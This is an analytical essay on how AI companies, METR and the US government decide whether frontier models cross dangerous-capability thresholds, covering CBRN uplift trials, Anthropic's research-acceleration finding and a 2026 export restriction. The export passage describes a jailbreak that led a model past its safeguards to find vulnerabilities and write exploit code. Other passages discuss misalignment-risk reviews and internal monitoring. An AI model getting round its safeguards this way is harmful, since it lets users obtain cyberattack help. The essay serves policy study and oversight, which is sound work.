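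For rare harms, a Bayesian network mostly records judgment as numbers. This is still better than an unexplained "holistic judgment", because a critic can change one probability and see whether the finding changes. But analysts also choose which variables to include, and an attack route that nobody thought of gets no probability. The network also does not set the limit, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive one.

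### Fixing the threat model in advance

Defenders of the measurement view can reply, as they did about the decision rule, that a regulator should fix the threat model before anyone tests an AI model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues came close to trying this in a large study at Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

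The 527 participants had limited training in the relevant science, and most had to have taken at least one college course. They planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to smuggle material. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500. Some could use a pre-release AI model and others an ordinary search engine. Experts then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likely success without knowing which ones involved AI.

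To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. A separate criterion was whether experts rated at least 10% of the AI-assisted work as reaching expert-level instruction.

| Type of weapon | Share rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
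|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

This is a cleaner demonstration than the two virus trials, because it involves only one model. The model crossed the threshold in all four domains by the expert-level criterion, but in only one by the uplift criterion. The result also depends on the cut-offs. The 10% cut-off for expert-level work came from discussions with experts. At 20%, the model would have fallen short in biology, and at 30%, in the nuclear domain too.

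The study gives the reply considerable support. Once Gupta and colleagues had set the criteria, they had little freedom to argue their way to a preferred result, and another team could repeat the study and compare findings. The criteria are therefore a large improvement on a phrase like "significantly help".

The scoring still relied on judgment, because the experts had to estimate whether plans that nobody may ever carry out would work. The study called in another expert when two differed by 30 percentage points or more on a plan's chance of success. Averaging makes such scores steadier, but the average will still be too high if experts as a group overrate written plans, as the virologists overrated novices.

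The finding also applies only to the kind of attacker in the threat model. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with no relevant knowledge and people with more than a little, so their study can't show that the model is safe for a trained chemist to use. A regulator could require a separate trial for each kind of attacker, but METR (2026) expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

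Fixed criteria also go out of date. Gupta and colleagues expect their scoring rules, cut-offs and scenarios to need recalibration as AI improves. Their baseline is also unstable, because they define uplift as the gain over "other publicly available research or tools". Those tools could now include other AI models, although their control groups had only a search engine. A regulator who adopted that wording would have to decide whether future control groups should have access to other AI models.

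A harder case is a model that passes the fixed test but turns out to be dangerous in some other way. Suppose a regulator defines the threshold by how much the model helps novices, and a trial finds no uplift for them, but several experienced virologists then report that the model solved a problem that had held up their work for months. If the regulator clears the model anyway, the finding is still a measurement, but it misses what may be the greater danger. If the regulator restricts the model, it is giving the virologists' reports more weight than the test and will have to defend that decision as a judgment.

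## Determinations made by AI companies

In most cases, AI companies themselves have decided whether a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold, often on conflicting evidence. They have repeatedly strengthened a model's safeguards without concluding that it had crossed the threshold, because they could not rule it out.

| Model | What would count as a crossing | The company's finding |
|---|---|---|
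| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Not determined, but treated as crossed |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Meaningfully helping a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | No definitive evidence, but treated as crossed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Cutting the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold | Early-warning level passed, threshold not reached |
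| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Probably crossed |

### "Cannot rule out" as a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. All its earlier models had the weaker ASL-2 protections. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to use ASL-3 if a model reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. When it announced the protections, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

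*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Because the evidence covered only part of the route to a weapon, it does not establish whether the model would significantly help a novice to finish.

Anthropic's rule worked like a guard band, because the company could clear a model only if it was "sufficiently far" below the threshold. But Anthropic put no number on that distance, so its leaders had to decide how wide the margin was. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the procedure the company adopted in October 2024. Staff had to make an affirmative case that the threshold was far enough away, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) made the final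 determination. The rule still led to different outcomes for different models. On the day it released Opus 4, Anthropic also released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

A finding that a laboratory "cannot rule out" a crossing describes the evidence as much as the model. One laboratory might test a model for a week and be unable to rule out a crossing, while another tests the same model for six months and rules it out, and both would be right. On the measurement view, competent laboratories should reach the same finding about a model, but here they should do so only if they have seen the same evidence.

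The finding can also depend on how well the company has prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on ASL-3 before any model required it, so by the time of Opus 4 a false alarm would do relatively little harm. Under the earlier rule for comparing losses, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should restrict any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being over the threshold. If having the safeguards ready halves the harm from a false alarm, a miss becomes 40 times as bad and the cut-off falls to 2.4%. A prepared company would then restrict a model with a 3% chance of being over the threshold, while an unprepared one would clear it. Both would be acting reasonably, but the unprepared company also has a strong motive to find that its model is safe.

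OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the model as having reached its High threshold and turned on the safeguards for that level.

Both companies announced what they would do but left open whether their models had crossed the threshold. This is close to the idea that accepting a hypothesis means choosing an action. It is more honest than presenting a precaution as a measurement, and a later measurement could still settle the question. But a company has less reason to look for the answer once the safeguards are in place. In August 2026, more than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic was still only "acting as though" its models had crossed its threshold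 for chemical and biological weapons, according to a news item on the investment platform Webull.

### An early warning from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its dangerous capability thresholds critical capability levels. To leave a safety margin, its early-warning tests use lower alert thresholds that a model should reach first. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google did not find that the model had reached the critical level, but thought a revised version might do so within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

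Of the four findings, the one that the model passed the alert threshold is the closest to a measurement, because the company compared test results with a threshold it had set beforehand. It is harder to determine whether the model has reached the critical level, because tests of hacking skill don't measure what an attack costs. To apply the "tenfold" criterion, someone has to estimate how many hours of skilled work the model replaces, and for which attackers.

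Newman and colleagues, who study AI risk thresholds at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed Google's openness. But they called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. The same complaint applies to the other three cases.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic came closer to a plain finding with Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the model's system card, gives the company's conclusion as "likely crossed". The main evidence was that the model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and that it combined knowledge from different fields well.

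This evidence doesn't quite match the threshold, which is about people with basic technical training. Anthropic may have reasoned that a model good enough to help experts must also help novices. That is plausible, but a novice may be unable to use advice that saves an expert weeks. In the 2025 laboratory trial, access to AI did not measurably help novices finish the core tasks.

Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk in this area "very low but not negligible" with safeguards such as real-time conversation filters in place. A model can cross the threshold and still, in the company's view, pose little danger, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, while the risk rating also takes safeguards into account.

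Anthropic's most drastic step was to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, from the same online summary, attributes the decision to a judgment about cyber risks that was separate from this finding and not required by the scaling policy. (The US government later restricted two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic made this decision itself.) If Anthropic had done only what its thresholds required, it could have released the model. This is a point in favour of discretion, but it also means that outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

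### Who decides under the companies' frameworks

Anthropic no longer relies on the rule it used for Opus 4, under which an ambiguous result was enough to require stronger safeguards. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has put less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on regular risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about overall risk. An ambiguous result is now one piece of evidence in that argument. Under the latest version, 3.4, Anthropic selects outside reviewers for its risk reports.

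Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still makes the determination, using automated tests, uplift trials and the work of outside experts. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, co-founded the company. He may well be the best-informed person for the job, but he has a large personal interest in the company's success.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils do the review. In all three companies, people who work for the developer make the finding.

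These are among the more developed arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, found that in most cases it was unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%.

### The November 2026 acceleration finding

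On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It made the announcement in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. The finding rested on the company's general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of the models it already had.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet this threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was close to that. The second is for the pace of progress to double, or be expected to double, with automation plausibly causing a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic has to compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI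 and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

Several assessors applied this test within a few months. METR, which had access to internal data from August to October, published a review of Anthropic's August risk report along with its own estimate. The next day, Ajeya Cotra gave a personal reading of the evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

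| Date in 2026 | Assessor | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | Not met: acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in its first amended S-1 | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly met by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already met |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
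| 10 November | Anthropic, in its second amended S-1 | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

The last two findings are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But they show that crossing this threshold is no longer just a fact about a model, the way weight is a fact about a metal bar.

#### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the estimate for eleven weeks and took no payment. It held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself.

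Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

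Even taken at face value, this result doesn't settle whether the rate has doubled. If the upper half of the interval roughly follows a bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. Someone who considers missing a real doubling more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should then treat the threshold as crossed.

The interval also leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic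 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold also requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress without much help from AI. Progress was relatively slow during part of METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's fastest progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, for example, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

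METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by 80%, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the acceleration.

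Cotra used a different check, asking how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. If better algorithms and more training computing normally each contribute half of progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing for experiments stays on trend, researchers have to work faster by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find as research advances.

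Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is surprisingly close to the figure of ten based on Cotra's assumptions. But small changes to those assumptions would change that figure a lot, staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement therefore only weakly confirms that progress had doubled.

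#### The public and private versions

Anthropic's August risk report had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

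In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR also thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

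METR is right about this. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is trivial when the estimate is uncertain by tens of per cent. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the estimate was almost at the threshold.

#### A crossing based on a forecast

Anthropic had good reasons to look ahead. It wrote in its filing that much of the evidence about its pace "is derived from lagging indicators", and it admitted in the first amendment that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

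A rule that waits for measurements to confirm that progress has sped up will always act late, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company's models normally gain one point a month on an index, each score has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, and the pace then doubles. The difference between two scores has an uncertainty of about 2.1 points. The extra progress would take more than four months to exceed twice that uncertainty, and by then the company would have made more progress than it used to make in eight months.

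A forecast cannot measure something that hasn't happened yet. A defender of the measurement view could at most treat it like a weather forecast, which people can check afterwards and whose makers have a known record of success. For that, Anthropic would have to say what it expects and by when. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date. If Anthropic's progress stays at its present pace for a year, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong. Responding to the finding could also make it impossible to test, because a company that slowed its research might never see the doubling it had predicted.

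Another assessor cannot repeat the forecast either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers accelerate, which is a serious safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR nevertheless noted that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

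More access might not have produced agreement, because even the people with the best data needed judgment to reach a finding from it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

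Most of the measures that follow from the finding are still plans. At this threshold, Anthropic intends to record critical AI development activity, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people or models inside the company, and do more ambitious security and alignment work. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

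The form of the announcement may also have mattered, because investors can sue over misleading omissions in a share prospectus. That gives a company a reason to disclose a possible crossing sooner. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Agreeing for different reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that two assessors can agree about an AI company's risk for quite different reasons. Readers therefore need to know those reasons, which they wouldn't if two laboratories had weighed a bar and gotten the same result.

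In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that models act on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic based the rating on eight claims, including that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

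If Anthropic is right, the risk could stay low as its models improve, as long as the training and safeguards keep up, but if METR is right, the rating will go out of date once the models become capable enough. An official who saw only that both had rated the risk "low" would not know when to reassess it.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR based this review solely on Anthropic's internal report. For example, an official might think there is a 30% chance that the risk is high, and consult an assessor who answers "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. An answer of "low" would reduce the official's estimate from 30% to about 22%. A second, fully independent "low" would reduce it to 16%, but a second assessor who repeated the first one's evidence would leave it at 22%. METR's review falls between these two cases, and Jurkovic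 and colleagues were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's feedback. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. In May, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

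Six months later, Anthropic met its threshold through just that kind of acceleration. In May, METR had found a gap in an argument rather than repeated a measurement. Finding such a gap is closer to the work of a referee or an appeal court than to that of a second laboratory.

### Caution and self-interest

Critics of company frameworks argue that vague thresholds let companies reach whatever finding suits them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports this concern. Most of the 12 companies it reviewed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for serious steps such as pausing development. All of them score below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for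 violating its own framework, but what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

The known cases don't fit the simplest version of this charge. The companies were unsure and chose caution with Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Mythos Preview and Astra, and again in November. As a result, OpenAI paid for heavy monitoring of Astra, and Anthropic gave up the revenue from a public release of Mythos Preview.

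A more defensible charge is that discretion lets a company choose when to make a finding and how to word it. Anthropic wrote the acceleration threshold, updated it during 2026, and described a figure of almost exactly 2 as "less than" 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times accepted versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also notes that the company's thresholds had become more detailed. Even so, Anthropic still had to choose the baseline, the data and how much to trust its own forecasts when applying the numerical acceleration threshold.

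A handful of cases reported by the companies themselves can't show how often discretion leads to a bad finding. Companies announce new safeguards prominently, while a finding of "not crossed" may get only a few lines in a long system card. The most dangerous error, clearing a model that is over the threshold, may go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model. Even if outsiders checked five "not crossed" findings at random and found every one correct, the true error rate could be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would be correct about one time in 20.

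Outsiders can't yet make even that small check because companies withhold much of the evidence behind their negative findings. In August, someone reading only Anthropic's public report could not tell whether "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97.

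## Determinations made by governments

Governments don't sell models, so they don't share the developers' conflict of interest, and they can enforce their findings. The US government's first attempts have had problems. In June 2026 it announced a process for identifying models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten days later, before the process existed, it restricted two of Anthropic's models. The European Union and California have laws on the same subject that work quite differently.

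### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

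The three agencies must assess models' cyber skills and "determine the threshold" above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. In the next sentence, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must first consult CISA, White House advisers and others. That sentence allows at least three readings:

- The director decides where the threshold lies. This is the most literal reading, because the threshold is the only thing that the previous sentence asks anyone to determine.
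- The director also decides whether each model crosses the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it this way, as do many other commentators.
- The director decides when to share assessments with developers. A letter from the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) describes the director's power in these terms.

If the director only sets the threshold, a laboratory could do the rest by running the benchmark and reporting whether a model exceeds it. If the director also rules on each model, the benchmark score may be one piece of evidence, and the same official writes the rule and applies it. The rest of the order doesn't settle which role the director has. Another clause lets developers "engage the Federal Government to determine" whether a model qualifies, without naming an official. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling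 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" either.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though several news reports described them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model then stays with the partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the White House adviser David Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

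Section 3 of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore can't rely on the order to challenge the finding. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that developers can decline the program but not the label.

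### Secret tests and a secret threshold

Hickok opposes the order's secrecy but gives the main argument for it, that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, as with the tests that NIST withholds from developers. Senator Budd, a Republican, supports a role for the NSA because of its cybersecurity expertise.

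These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't justify hiding what counts as crossing the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She notes that the US government has for decades published export limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model.

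That is harder for hacking ability than for key length, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But with a published description of the threshold, a developer could at least test its finished model and see roughly where it stood. Outsiders could also ask whether the NSA had set the threshold sensibly, which is a policy question they could discuss without secret test data.

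Secrecy also makes a result much harder to check. Until June, the government's main public source of results was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the Commerce Department. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five leading developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its director, Chris Fall, described its work as "measurement science".

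About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report, which also said that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, and cited its public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of why publishing is valuable. CAISI's director has since resigned after three months in the job, as The National CIO Review reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

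A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that large companies had read the framework in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. A small developer may therefore not know the rules its bigger competitors are preparing for.

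The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question bears on the measurement view because the UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models, and its results are one of the few ways to check a classified US finding. If US agencies insisted on testing first, the UK's results might arrive too late to affect the decision, and if they insisted on being the only testers, nobody outside the US government could repeat the work with similar access.

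### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

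Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the stated reason was the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could have named a type of risk without giving evidence that it was present.

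The cause appears to have been a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

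Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, faced questions about this in Congress in July. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that no other department had to sign off on such a letter, and that none had formally reviewed this one.

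Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak from the start. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit.

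The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. In his letter, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

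### What anyone had measured

The dispute was over whether someone could get the dangerous abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5, out of Fable 5, and who would do so. Nobody disputed that Mythos 5 was dangerous. Anthropic itself describes it as better than every other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws.

| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Can the technique get past Fable 5's safeguards? | Yes, on a small number of flaws in Amazon's report |
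| Does it give users anything that weaker models lack? | Anthropic tested several weaker models on the same flaws and found that it did not |
| Does it work for many kinds of attack? | Anthropic knew of no jailbreak this broad, after thousands of hours of testing |
| Would foreign military intelligence use the models? | Lutnick named the risk but gave no evidence for it |

The second row contains the closest thing to a measurement, and it favours Anthropic. But Amazon demonstrated the jailbreak on a task that even Haiku 4.5 can do, which sets only a low minimum for what the jailbreak could unlock. Finding out more would require testing it on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can complete. Anthropic wrote that the jailbreak had exposed no such ability, but it gave no results from harder tasks.

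The third row is also weaker than it looks. Suppose testers spent 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. If discoveries occur randomly at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. After a public release, 125 attackers working eight hours each could put in 1,000 hours in a day. Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it relied on monitoring as well as blocking.

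The last row required forecasting what foreign governments would do. CAISI could test how well the safeguards held up, but it could not test what a foreign intelligence service intended to do. Intelligence agencies may have had relevant information. Officials probably could not have published all of it, but they could have told a court or members of Congress with security clearances that it existed.

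According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, and CAISI was no longer publishing its own results. If the account is accurate, a testing body and a deciding authority in the same department tended toward different conclusions. The order could still have been justified, because strong safeguards reduce the chance of a disaster without eliminating it, and someone has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

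Officials could have been right both to issue the order and to lift it. Suppose they first saw a 10% chance that the jailbreak would unlock the model's most dangerous abilities. Under the earlier rule, which treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they should restrict the model whenever that chance is above 4.8%. Then they receive the results of the comparison with weaker models. If a serious jailbreak would look this harmless 20% of the time, and a minor one 90% of the time, the chance that it is serious falls to about 2.4%, and officials should lift the restriction.

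There is no public sign that they reasoned this way. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked which tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had held every model to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions. When the department lifted them, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

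One change was that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 99% figure is a measurement, but only of success against one technique, which by Anthropic's account had unlocked only routine defensive work.

The classified benchmark could not have supplied the missing evidence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the government acted before it could have rolled out the testing process the executive order called for.

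Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days because of the restriction, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The restriction also cut off foreign organisations that wanted to use the model to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. An official comparing the harm of restricting a model unnecessarily with the harm of missing a dangerous one would have to include the vulnerabilities left unfixed.

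### Why critics call it licensing

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, called the order "de facto mandatory" licensing as soon as it appeared. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case at greater length, citing the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a wide release.

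Officials have used similar language. Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 helped to "analyze and approve" the model. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the route in the executive order. Kessler's statement is probably the critics' best evidence, because he controls those tools.

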